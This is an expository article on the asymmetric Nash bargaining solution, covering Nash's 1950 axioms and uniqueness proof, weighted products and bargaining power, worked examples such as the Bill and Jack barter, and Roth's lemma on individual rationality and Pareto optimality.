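# The asymmetric Nash bargaining solution: Pareto optimality, individual rationality and bargaining power

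## The bargaining problem and Nash's 1950 solution

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. In the simplest case, a donor offers two people 100 dollars if they can agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Both would rather settle, but every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. An employer and a trade union face the same kind of problem, as do two governments negotiating over trade and a monopolist dealing with the only possible buyer.

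The asymmetric Nash bargaining solution is a rule for selecting one agreement from all those the parties could make. It generalises the rule John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. A party's gain is the value of the agreement to it minus the value of having no agreement. The asymmetric version gives the two gains unequal weights.

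Economists had written about such two-sided monopolies since the nineteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recast them as games in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Nash objected that their theory did not try to work out what the opportunity to bargain is worth to each side. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) traces Nash's idea to a paper he wrote as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, before he learned that game theory existed.

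In his 1950 paper, Nash listed a few conditions that any sensible outcome should meet and showed that only one rule meets them all. He did not model offers, counter-offers or deadlines. He also idealised the bargainers, assuming that they are highly rational, can compare their own desires accurately, know each other's tastes in full, and are "equal in bargaining skill".

### Utility and its arbitrary scales

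Money is a poor measure of what a bargainer gains, because a hundred dollars may matter much more to one person than to another, and many agreements are not about money. Nash therefore used von Neumann and Morgenstern's numerical utility, which measures how strongly a person wants something by the risks they would take to get it.

Take someone who may receive anything between nothing and 100 dollars. Give "nothing" the utility 0 and "100 dollars" the utility 1. To find the utility of 36 dollars, look for the lottery that the person finds exactly as good as 36 dollars for certain. If it is a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a 40 per cent chance of nothing, then 36 dollars has the utility 0.6. Someone who cares only about the average winnings would put it at 0.36, and the difference between the two figures is a measure of the first person's dislike of risk. Nash listed the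 assumptions under which this works. Among them, a person can rank any two prospects, the rankings are transitive, and replacing one part of a lottery with something equally desirable leaves the whole equally desirable. The utility of a lottery is then the average of the utilities of its prizes, each counted by its probability:

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. A utility of 12 for one party and 5 for the other therefore does not mean that the first is happier, because the two numbers are on unrelated scales.

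### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Every possible agreement gives each party some utility, so it can be drawn as a point x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The feasible set, S, contains every point the parties can reach by agreement, including an agreement to hold a lottery. Özgür Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot decide between the park and the cinema and may agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them the average of their own utilities from the two outings. Because such lotteries are always available, the straight line between any two points of S also lies in S, so S is convex. Nash also assumed that S is bounded and contains its boundary, so that a best point always exists.

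The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of utilities that the parties get if they fail to agree. Either party can impose it by refusing to agree, while any other point requires the consent of both. An agreement is therefore individually rational only if neither party gets less than its disagreement utility. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of S, where neither party can gain without the other losing. Nash considered only problems in which some agreement makes both parties better off than at d.

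If both people value money linearly, S for the 100 dollars is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the frontier is the sloping side. Every point on that side is efficient and individually rational, so these two conditions alone don't determine how the money is divided.

### Nash's four axioms

A solution in Nash's sense is a function f that assigns to each bargaining problem (S, d) one point f(S, d) in S. Kıbrıs understands Nash to be predicting what bargainers will do, but notes that such a function can also be read as advice of the kind an arbitrator might give. Nash's axioms are conditions on f, and each can be defended on either reading.

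Nash's first condition, Pareto optimality, rules out any outcome that both parties could improve on. Formally, if S contains points x and y with y₁ > x₁ and y₂ > x₂, then f(S, d) ≠ x. This is the weak form of the condition, and Nash imposes it because rational people will not sign an agreement when another available one is better for both.

Scale invariance follows from the fact that utility scales are arbitrary. If every point (x₁, x₂), including the disagreement point, is replaced with (a₁x₁ + b₁, a₂x₂ + b₂), for any positive a₁ and a₂ and any b₁ and b₂, the solution must change by the same conversion. Nash built this requirement into the choice of utility functions instead of listing it as a separate condition. The economist Alvin Roth stated it as an axiom in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977), as most later authors do.

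Then there is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that the parties would choose some point from a large set T, and that T then shrinks to a smaller set S which still contains that point. They should still choose it:

if S ⊆ T and f(T, d) is in S, then f(S, d) = f(T, d).

Nash defended this condition by arguing that if two people think a certain bargain in S is fair given all the options in T, they should be willing to agree not to pursue any option outside S. This condition has drawn the most criticism of the four, because options that nobody chooses may still affect what a party can reasonably ask for.

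The last axiom, symmetry, requires that the parties get equal utilities in a symmetric problem, so f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d). A problem is symmetric if d₁ = d₂ and if (x₂, x₁) is in S whenever (x₁, x₂) is.

### The theorem and its proof

Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. It selects the point of S that maximises

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

among the points with x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂. The restriction matters because two losses multiplied together also make a positive number.

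If both players value money linearly, the rule gives each 50 of the 100 dollars, since s(100 − s) is largest at s = 50. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the solution is t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's utility numbers leaves the tariff at 1/2, as scale invariance requires. But if the candidate is risk-averse, with utility √t, the product (1 − t)√t is largest at t = 1/3. The symmetric solution can thus favour one side even when that side is not assumed to be the better negotiator.

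Nash illustrated his solution with a swap between two people, Bill and Jack, who own a few small objects and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, together worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife, together worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product 56. If he gave up a box in addition to the original four objects, the gains would be 8 and 6, and the product 48.

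The product rule does satisfy the axioms. An agreement that is better for both has a larger product. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so the largest stays the largest. A point that is best in a large set is still best in any smaller set that contains it. Symmetry takes one more fact, which is that the maximum is unique. Suppose that two different points had the same, largest product P. Measure utilities from d and call the points x and y. The point halfway between them is in S, by convexity, and its product is

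¼(x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁) = ¼(2P + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁).

The last two terms multiply to P², so their sum is at least 2P, with equality only if the points coincide. Two distinct points would therefore have a midpoint with a product above P, which is impossible. In a symmetric problem, the mirror image of the best point has the same product, so the two points coincide and lie on the diagonal.

Proving that no other solution satisfies the four axioms is harder. Let f be any solution that satisfies them, and let m be the point that maximises the product in some problem (S, d). We need to show that f chooses m.

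1. Rescale. Subtract d₁ from the first party's utilities and divide by m₁ − d₁, and do the same for the second party with d₂ and m₂ − d₂. The disagreement point is now (0, 0) and m is (1, 1). By scale invariance this is harmless, because the conversion can be undone at the end.

2. Show that every point of S now lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Suppose that some point y of S had y₁ + y₂ > 2. Move a small fraction t of the way from (1, 1) towards y. The point reached is in S, by convexity, and its product is 1 + t(y₁ + y₂ − 2) + t²(y₁ − 1)(y₂ − 1). For small enough t the last term is negligible and the middle one is positive, so the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product in S.

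3. Enclose S in a symmetric region. Because S is bounded, a large enough square T will contain it, drawn with one side along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 and the rest below that line, and placed so that the diagonal x₁ = x₂ cuts it into mirror halves.

4. Solve the problem for T. By symmetry f must choose a point on the diagonal, and the only point there that both parties could not improve on is (1, 1). So f(T, d) = (1, 1).

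5. Go back to S. It is a part of T and contains (1, 1), so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives f(S, d) = (1, 1) as well. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into m.

### Equal bargaining skill

The proof uses symmetry only in the fourth step. Without it, Pareto optimality would still require the chosen point to lie on the side of the square along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, but would allow any point on that side. For example, f could choose (1.4, 0.6), which gives the first party more than twice as much as the second even though the problem is symmetric on these scales. The fifth step might then fail too, since (1.4, 0.6) need not belong to S.

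Nash wrote in 1950 that the symmetry axiom "expresses equality of bargaining skill", though he had second thoughts about this interpretation in 1953. The theory needs some such assumption because its solution depends only on the feasible set S and the disagreement point d. Suppose that one of the two people dividing the 100 dollars has negotiated for a living for thirty years and the other has never haggled over anything. S is the same triangle as before and d is still (0, 0), so the solution cannot reflect the difference in experience, and with symmetry added it must give them 50 dollars each. Kıbrıs therefore restricts the axiom to cases in which the bargainers have equal power.

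*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds the symmetry axiom less demanding and treats it as undisputed, because it "merely states that it does not matter which player is called player 1". This reading is close to the more demanding one. Swapping the names makes no difference as long as they carry no information about the players. But if an economist always uses "party 1" for the employer, or for the more patient of the two, the name carries information that S and d leave out, and there is no longer any reason to insist on an equal division.

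Histories of the subject usually name two works as the first to show what is left of Nash's result if the parties may be unequal in this way. Anbarci and Sun's *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2012) credits John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing the asymmetric solutions in 1972 and Ehud Kalai with a much simpler derivation in 1977. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) repeats the attribution.

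The credit to Harsanyi and Selten needs a qualification. In their article, *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, each party may be one of several types, such as a high-cost or low-cost seller, and only that party knows which. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), their solution maximises the product of all the types' gains, each raised to the power of that type's probability. Although the axioms still include a version of symmetry, the exponents can be unequal because they reflect how likely each type is, not how well anyone bargains.

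Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) returns to Nash's original problem, in which both sides have complete information. It drops the symmetry axiom and finds every solution that satisfies the other axioms. These solutions still maximise a product of the two parties' gains, but the product may give one party's gain more weight than the other's.

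## The weighted product and how the weight divides the gain

Let α be a number strictly between 0 and 1. In the asymmetric Nash solution it serves as party 1's bargaining weight, and 1 − α as party 2's. For each bargaining problem (S, d), the solution selects the point of S that maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^α × (x₂ − d₂)^(1−α)

among the points with x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂. The two brackets are the parties' gains, written g₁ and g₂ from here on. If α = 1/2, the expression is the square root of Nash's product. The larger of two positive numbers also has the larger square root, so the same agreement maximises both, and the symmetric Nash solution is one member of a family that has a member for every α.

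Suppose two people who value money linearly are dividing the 100 dollars, and the first has a weight of 0.7. An equal split makes the weighted product 50. The product rises to about 54.3 if the first person gets 70 dollars, and falls back to about 52.8 if she gets 80. It is largest when she gets exactly 70 dollars.

Multiplying party 1's gain by a constant, say 3, would triple the product for every agreement and leave the best one unchanged, for the same reason that a change in the units of utility has no effect. An exponent does change the ranking, but only the ratio of the two exponents matters. Raising one gain to the power 7 and the other to the power 3 gives the tenth power of the product with exponents 0.7 and 0.3, and taking a tenth power preserves the order of positive numbers. Vazirani (2010), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, uses this freedom to replace fractional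 weights with whole numbers, under the name "clout". A weight is therefore always relative to the other party's. If both negotiators become twice as skilful and this doubles both exponents, the agreement stays the same.

Logarithms make the role of the weights easier to see. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

α ln g₁ + (1 − α) ln g₂,

and a small change in the logarithm of a gain is a proportional change in the gain itself. A small step towards party 1 is therefore an improvement if α times the percentage rise in party 1's gain exceeds 1 − α times the percentage fall in party 2's. Starting from an equal split of the 100 dollars, moving one dollar adds 2 per cent to one gain and takes 2 per cent from the other, so a weight of 0.7 favours the move. At 70 and 30, one more dollar would add about 1.4 per cent to the first gain and take 3.3 per cent from the second. Multiplied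 by 0.7 and 0.3, both come to 1 per cent, and there is no reason to move further. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, suggest reading the rule in this way if an arbitrator is applying it: the arbitrator measures a change by the differences in the logarithms and approves it if their weighted sum is positive.

Like Nash's product, the weighted product has only one best point. If two points tied for best, the point halfway between them would be better than both, because the logarithm of an average is greater than the average of the logarithms.

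### The exchange rate at the solution

Suppose that the Pareto frontier is a smooth curve, x₂ = φ(x₁). Its slope φ′ is negative, and its size is the amount of utility that party 2 loses for each small unit that party 1 gains. Along the frontier, the quantity to maximise is

α ln(x₁ − d₁) + (1 − α) ln(φ(x₁) − d₂).

At the maximum its derivative is zero:

α/g₁ + (1 − α) φ′(x₁)/g₂ = 0.

Rearranged, this is the tangency condition:

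φ′(x₁) = −[α/(1 − α)] × (g₂/g₁).

The right-hand side is the slope of a curve along which the weighted product is constant, so the condition holds where such a curve is tangent to the frontier. Since S is convex and the logarithmic expression is concave, a point that satisfies the condition is the solution.

Multiplying both sides by −g₁/g₂ turns the left-hand side into the elasticity of the frontier, which is the percentage of its gain that party 2 loses when party 1's gain rises by 1 per cent. In *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation*, Matveenko describes the asymmetric Nash solution as the point on the frontier where this elasticity equals the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's. With equal weights, the parties stop where raising party 1's gain by a further 1 per cent would reduce party 2's by 1 per cent. If party 1 has a weight of 2/3, they stop where it would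 reduce party 2's by 2 per cent. Rescaling either party's utility makes no difference because percentages have no units.

The ratio of the gains generally differs from the ratio of the weights. Suppose the frontier is a quarter of a circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, with the disagreement point at the centre. Its slope is −x₁/x₂, and putting this into the tangency condition gives x₁² = α and x₂² = 1 − α. A party with a weight of 0.8 then has four times the weight of the other but only twice the gain, about 0.89 against 0.45. As the favoured party's gain grows, the other party has to give up more for each extra unit, which limits how much the favoured party gains.

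There is also a geometrical way to find this point. The tangent to the frontier at the solution can be extended to one end where party 2 gains nothing and another where party 1 gains nothing. The tangency condition implies that party 1 would gain g₁/α at the first end and party 2 would gain g₂/(1 − α) at the second. The solution therefore lies a fraction α of the way from the second end to the first, so with equal weights it is the midpoint. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, prove this proportionality for a wide class of problems, including some in which S is not convex.

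### Dividing a transferable gain

The formula takes its simplest form when the parties can pass utility to each other one for one, as they can with money that both value linearly. If the most they can have between them is a total M, the frontier is the line x₁ + x₂ = M, and its slope is −1 everywhere. The tangency condition then becomes g₁/g₂ = α/(1 − α). Together the gains amount to M − d₁ − d₂, the surplus from agreeing, so

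x₁ = d₁ + α(M − d₁ − d₂)

x₂ = d₂ + (1 − α)(M − d₁ − d₂).

Each party first receives what it would have had without an agreement, and the weights then divide the rest.

Kryskowski and Kryskowski (2020), in *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty*, use this formula to work out what an infringer should pay a patent holder. Suppose a patented product earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. The patent holder could earn the equivalent of a tenth of that profit by dealing with someone else, and the manufacturer could earn three tenths by using another technology. That leaves six tenths as surplus. With equal weights, the patent holder receives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of the profit, which is a royalty of 10 per cent of revenue. The manufacturer keeps the other 60 per cent of the profit because its alternative is worth more. If the patent holder's weight is 2/3, the royalty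 rises to 12.5 per cent.

Economists often use this formula directly, without maximising anything. It is common in the economics of search, where workers and firms, or buyers and sellers, must find one another before they bargain; Anbarci and Sun call the asymmetric Nash solutions the workhorse of that literature. The formula is convenient partly because the weight affects only the payment between the parties, not what they agree to do. In *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019), an insurer passes part of its risk to a reinsurer for a premium, and both sides assess the result using a risk measure. A higher weight for the reinsurer raises the premium, but the efficient choice of which losses to cover is the same at every weight.

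The formula's popularity has led to the misunderstanding that α is always party 1's share of the total gain. That share, g₁/(g₁ + g₂), equals α only when g₁/g₂ = α/(1 − α), and the tangency condition allows this only where the frontier has slope −1. For the share to equal α at every weight, the frontier must have slope −1 everywhere, which is the transferable case.

Danthine and Navarro (2010), in *How to Add Apples and Pears*, show that the weights need not match the shares when utility is not linear in money. Two people, A and B, divide 10 units of money and get nothing if they disagree. B's utility is linear in money, but A's is the square root of the amount A receives, y. If A's weight is α, the weighted product is (√y)^α × (10 − y)^(1−α), so the exponents on the two amounts of money are α/2 and 1 − α. Only their ratio matters, and dividing each by their sum gives A a fraction α/(2 −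 α) of the money. With equal weights A gets a third, just as the risk-averse candidate country did in Kıbrıs's tariff example. To get half of the money, A needs a weight of 2/3. The utility gains are then √5, or about 2.24, for A and 5 for B, so they don't match the two-to-one ratio of the weights either.

The proportion reappears once both gains are in the same units. In the last case, an extra unit of money at the agreed division adds about 0.224 to A's utility and 1 to B's. Danthine and Navarro use these marginal utilities as an exchange rate. B's gain of 5 converts to about 1.12 in A's units, so the joint surplus in those units is 2.24 + 1.12 = 3.35, and A has two thirds of it. In B's units the joint surplus is 15, although the parties are dividing only 10 units of money, and B's 5 is a third of that surplus. Nobody can calculate the joint surplus before knowing the agreement, because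 the exchange rate depends on where the agreement lies on the frontier. A change in the weight, or in A's dislike of risk, changes the size of the joint surplus as well as its division. Danthine and Navarro therefore warn against comparing joint surpluses between model economies with different preferences without first fixing the units. Maximising the weighted product directly avoids the problem, because it doesn't require adding the two gains together.

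### Several parties, and the weighted sum

With n parties who must all consent to an agreement, each party i has a positive weight wᵢ, and the solution maximises

g₁^w₁ × g₂^w₂ × … × gₙ^wₙ

over the individually rational points of S. Again only the proportions matter, so the weights can add up to 1, which leaves n − 1 of them free. The tangency condition holds for every pair of parties with the rest held fixed. If utility is transferable, party i receives dᵢ plus a fraction wᵢ of the surplus. Three parties with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 who have 60 to share and nothing to fall back on would get 30, 20 and 10.

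The solution can also be described as the agreement with the largest weighted sum of utilities. Take the gains g₁, …, gₙ at the solution and give each party the multiplier μᵢ = wᵢ/gᵢ. No point of S then has a larger value of μ₁x₁ + … + μₙxₙ than the solution itself. To see why, suppose that some point y did. S is convex, so the parties could move a small fraction t of the way from the solution towards y. To a first approximation, each logarithm ln gᵢ would change by t(yᵢ − xᵢ)/gᵢ, and the weighted sum of logarithms would change by

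t[μ₁(y₁ − x₁) + … + μₙ(yₙ − xₙ)],

which is positive. The parties would have found a point with a larger weighted product than the maximum.

Matveenko credits this view of the solution to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1969 interpreted such multipliers as rates of exchange between people's utilities, comparable to the prices of currencies. At these rates, party i's converted gain is μᵢgᵢ = wᵢ. The bargaining weights are therefore always the parties' shares of the total converted gain, and Danthine and Navarro's correction is the two-party case. If the weights are equal, the agreement both maximizes the total converted gain and divides it equally, at the same set of rates.

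The solution is still not an ordinary weighted sum, because the multipliers depend on the gains and hence on the solution they are supposed to identify. An arbitrator could search for the solution by starting from some agreement, taking the exchange rate there, finding the agreement at which the converted gains are in the right proportion, and repeating, but this procedure does not always converge. Take the quarter circle with equal weights and starting gains of 0.8 and 0.6. The slope there makes a unit for party 1 worth 4/3 of a unit for party 2, and the converted gains are equal at (0.6, 0.8). The exchange rate at that point is 3/4, which leads back to (0.8, 0.6), so the procedure alternates between these two points and never reaches the solution between them, at about (0.71, 0.71). For a family of curves that includes the quarter circle, Matveenko finds that the procedure converges to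 the solution when the frontier is less strongly curved than the quarter circle.

Maximising a sum of utilities with weights fixed in advance is a different rule. *Rational Bargaining* defines a version that first rescales each party's utility to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the party's best outcome. If two people who value money linearly divide 100 dollars by that rule, the one with the larger weight gets all of it, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The asymmetric Nash solution would give them 51 and 49 dollars.

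### Bill and Jack with unequal weights

Nash's barter example can show how the weight works when the bargainers have no money to exchange. Nash listed what each object is worth to each of the two men, and the frontier follows from that list.

In the trade that is best for Bill without making Jack worse off, Jack gives up the pen, toy, knife and hat for the book and the whip. Bill gains 18 and Jack gains 0. Bill can then make concessions, starting with those where he loses least for each unit Jack gains. If he gives up the bat, he loses 2 and Jack gains 2, and the same is true if he lets Jack keep the hat. Together these concessions bring the gains to 14 for Bill and 4 for Jack, or (14, 4). If Bill also gives up the ball, he loses 2 and Jack gains 1, which leads to (12, 5), the bargain with the largest product of gains. Letting Jack keep the knife takes 6 from Bill and gives Jack 2, for gains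 of (6, 7). The next concessions are the toy and the box, and with each Bill loses 4 and Jack gains 1. Conceding both would leave Bill worse off than before the trade, but he can concede one and toss a coin over the other, which gives the last point, (0, 8.5). Lotteries over the individual objects fill in the straight lines between these points, with slopes of −1, −1/2, −1/3 and −1/4.

The solution when Bill has a weight of α can be found by extending each line until it meets the axes. The line for the ball runs from a gain of 22 for Bill alone to a gain of 11 for Jack alone. If that entire line were the frontier, Bill would get 22α and Jack 11(1 − α). For α = 0.6, the gains are 13.2 and 4.4. This point is on the part of the line that belongs to the frontier, where Bill's gain is between 12 and 14. All other possible bargains lie on or below the line, so none has a higher weighted product,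 and this is the solution. Likewise, Bill's gain would be 27α on the line for the knife, 18α on the first line and 34α on the last.

| Bill's weight | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | The bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 7 | Bill gives the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen and the toy |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 | The same, with a 35 per cent chance that Bill also gets the knife |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | Bill gets the knife for certain |
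| 0.6 | 13.2 | 4.4 | The same, with a 60 per cent chance that Bill keeps the ball |
| 0.7 | 14 | 4 | Bill keeps the ball for certain |
| 0.9 | 16.2 | 1.8 | Bill also gets the hat, and has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the bat |

At a weight of 0.5, neither extended line gives a point on its own segment. The line for the ball would give Bill 11, below the 12 where its segment begins, and the line for the knife would give him 13.5, above the 12 where its segment ends. The solution is therefore the corner between them. Jack's gain there is 5, so one more unit would raise it by 20 per cent. He can get that unit only through a better chance of keeping the knife, which would reduce Bill's gain by 3 units, or 25 per cent. This raises the weighted product only if 20(1 − α) is greater than 25α, which requires α to be below 4/9. In the other direction, a better chance of keeping the ball would bring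 Bill 2 units, or about 16.7 per cent, for each unit that Jack loses. This raises the product only if α is above 6/11. Between 4/9 and 6/11, neither change raises the product, so Bill and Jack strike the same bargain.

The other two corners are also solutions for a range of weights, (6, 7) from 3/17 to 2/9 and (14, 4) from 7/11 to 7/9. Together, the three ranges cover about 29 per cent of all possible weights. Every two-party problem with a frontier made of straight lines has this structure, and Vazirani shows that linear programming is enough to find the solution, whether at a corner or on an edge.

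### What a higher weight can and cannot do

In the table Bill's gain never falls as his weight increases, and this is true in general. Let x be the pair of gains at the solution for a weight α, and y the pair for a larger weight β. Each maximises its own weighted sum of logarithms, so

α ln x₁ + (1 − α) ln x₂ ≥ α ln y₁ + (1 − α) ln y₂

β ln y₁ + (1 − β) ln y₂ ≥ β ln x₁ + (1 − β) ln x₂.

Add the two lines, collect the terms and divide by β − α. What remains is ln y₁ − ln y₂ ≥ ln x₁ − ln x₂, or

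y₁/y₂ ≥ x₁/x₂.

The ratio of party 1's gain to party 2's cannot fall, so if party 1's gain fell, party 2's would have to fall too. Both would then have been better off at x, which contradicts the choice of y. By the same reasoning, party 2's gain cannot rise.

How much the gain moves depends on the frontier. Raising Bill's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 increases his gain from 8.1 to 10.8, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.54 has no effect. If the parties cannot use lotteries and the frontier is dented inwards, a tiny change in weight can make the gain jump. Qin and colleagues give an example in which the frontier runs in a straight line from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2) and from there to (0, 1), with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Two points maximise the weighted product when party 1's weight is about 0.561. Party 1's gain is about 0.21 just below that weight and about 0.56 just above it. An inward curve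 does not always cause a jump. For example, two firms with different production costs that fix prices together but cannot pay each other have a frontier that curves inwards, but under Qin and colleagues' assumptions about costs and profits there is a single solution at every weight.

The shape of the frontier can matter as much as the weight does. In his 1950 paper, Nash also considered barterers who have money and value each object at an amount of it. Bill and Jack would then choose a trade with the largest total gain, which is 18, and divide the total with a payment. For example, Bill gives up the book, whip and bat for the pen, toy and knife, and pays Jack 5, so that each gains 9. Bill keeps the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack. In the pure barter with equal weights, he gives it to Jack because he has no way to compensate Jack that takes less from his own gain. Money reduces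 Bill's gain from 12 to 9. He would gain 9 without money only if his weight were 1/3, and he would need a weight of 2/3 to gain 12 with money.

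## Individual rationality and Pareto optimality

Each trade that the weights selected for Bill and Jack is individually rational, because it leaves both men better off than no trade, and Pareto optimal, because neither man could gain more without a loss to the other. The asymmetric Nash solution has both properties in every bargaining problem, provided that neither weight is zero. Each property has a weaker and a stronger form, and several of the results that follow hold for only one of the two forms.

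### Weaker and stronger forms

Nash's axiom is the weak form of Pareto optimality, which rules out only agreements that could be improved for both parties at once. The strong form also rules out any agreement that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Suppose the donor of the 100 dollars forbids the first person to take more than 60. If the two settle on 60 and 20 dollars and hand the rest back, their agreement is weakly Pareto optimal, because the first person cannot get more. It is not strongly Pareto optimal, because the second person could have had 40. Without the cap the two forms coincide, since any money left over could be split between both people.

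Plain individual rationality requires that each party get at least its disagreement utility, while the strict form requires that each get more. If two people get nothing when they disagree, giving one of them 100 dollars and the other nothing satisfies only the plain form, because the second person is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Terminology varies, and Roth uses "individual rationality" for the strict form.

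Neither property implies the other. Suppose Bill keeps all his own objects and takes all of Jack's, so that Bill gains 22 and Jack loses 6. This outcome is strongly Pareto optimal, because Bill values every object and Jack could recover something only at Bill's expense. But it is not individually rational, because Jack would be better off without a deal. A rule that always selects the disagreement point is individually rational in the plain sense but not Pareto optimal, because it forgoes every beneficial trade, including the one that would have given Bill 12 and Jack 5.

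Pareto optimality depends only on the feasible set, while individual rationality depends on how an agreement compares with the disagreement point. Requiring both in the barter leaves only the stretch of the frontier from (18, 0) to (0, 8.5). The weights determine which point on that stretch the two men choose.

### Why the weighted solution has both properties

Let (S, d) be a problem in which some agreement makes both parties better off than at d, and let x be a point that maximises the weighted product. Such a point exists because S is bounded and contains its boundary.

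The solution x is strictly individually rational, meaning that both parties gain from it. Some feasible agreement makes both parties better off, and the weighted product of their gains is positive there. If either party gained nothing at x, the product would be zero and x would not maximize it.

Now suppose x were not strongly Pareto optimal. Then S would contain a point y that is better than x for one party and no worse for the other. Raising positive numbers to a positive power preserves their order, so one factor of the weighted product would be larger at y and the other at least as large. Since both factors are positive, the whole product would be larger at y, which contradicts the choice of x. This step requires strict individual rationality, because a larger gain multiplied by zero would still give zero.

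The arguments so far have not used convexity, but it matters for uniqueness, as Nash noted for the symmetric case. If there were two maximisers, the point halfway between them would have a higher Nash product than either, and convexity ensures that this point is feasible.

The proof also shows why both weights must be positive. With α = 1, party 2's gain is raised to the power 0 and drops out, so the rule maximises only party 1's gain among the individually rational points. Bill would get 18 and Jack nothing, which is individually rational only in the plain sense. With the cap of 60 dollars, the rule would rank giving the second person 40 dollars and giving them nothing equally, although only the first division is strongly Pareto optimal.

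Strict individual rationality promises little by itself, since a gain of one cent satisfies it. On a convex set the weighted solution guarantees more than that. Let M₁ be the most that party 1 could gain without pushing party 2 below its disagreement utility, and convert gains at the rates α/g₁ and (1 − α)/g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gains at the solution. At these rates the solution has a converted total of exactly 1, and no feasible agreement has a larger one. The agreement that gives party 1 its maximum has a total of at least αM₁/g₁, so αM₁/g₁ ≤ 1, or

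g₁ ≥ αM₁.

Each party thus gets at least its weight times its best possible gain. Bill's best possible gain is 18, so with a weight of 0.2 he is guaranteed 3.6, and he gets 6. Jack's best possible gain is 8.5, so with a weight of 0.8 he is guaranteed 6.8, and he gets 7.

### Roth's lemma

Nash included Pareto optimality among his axioms, but Roth showed in 1977 that strict individual rationality can replace it. Roth's lemma states that any solution satisfying scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and strict individual rationality selects a strongly Pareto optimal point. Theorists generally consider individual rationality the more elementary requirement. Each party can check it alone, whereas Pareto optimality is a requirement on the two parties together.

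Let the disagreement point be (0, 0). The solution f always selects a point at which both utilities are positive, so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing the points of S where either utility is zero or negative does not change the selected point. The proof then has four steps.

1. Enlarge S to a set T by allowing the parties to throw utility away. T contains every point with non-negative utilities that is no better for either party than some point of S. The strongly Pareto optimal points of S and T are the same.

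2. Let z = f(T), and suppose that z is not strongly Pareto optimal. Then T contains a different point t with t₁ ≥ z₁ and t₂ ≥ z₂. Define a = z₁/t₁ and b = z₂/t₂. Both are positive, neither exceeds 1, and at least one is below 1.

3. Multiply party 1's utilities throughout T by a, and party 2's by b, and call the result T′. Every point of T′ is also in T, because shrinking utilities is one way of throwing some away. T′ also contains z, which is what t turns into. By the independence of irrelevant alternatives, f(T′) = z. By scale invariance, f(T′) = (az₁, bz₂). These are different points, because z₁ and z₂ are positive and a or b is below 1. The supposition was therefore false.

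4. So z is strongly Pareto optimal in T, and hence it belongs to S. By the independence of irrelevant alternatives once more, f(S) = z.

Suppose a rule for dividing the 100 dollars gives each person 30 and leaves 40 undivided, although they could have had 60 and 40. Then a is 30/60 = 1/2 and b is 30/40 = 3/4. Multiplying the first person's amounts by a and the second's by b shrinks the triangle with corners at 100 and 100 to one with corners at 50 and 75. The point (30, 30) lies on the edge of the smaller triangle, so a rule that ignores irrelevant alternatives must still choose it. But the smaller triangle is also the original problem in different units, so the rule must also choose (15, 22.5), which is impossible. An efficient rule avoids this contradiction because the shrinking always removes the point it chose.

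With symmetry added, Nash's theorem implies that his solution is the only one that satisfies scale invariance, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, symmetry and strict individual rationality. The lemma doesn't require symmetry or exactly two parties. It also applies to unequal bargainers, which is why Qin and colleagues can define the asymmetric solution without mentioning Pareto optimality.

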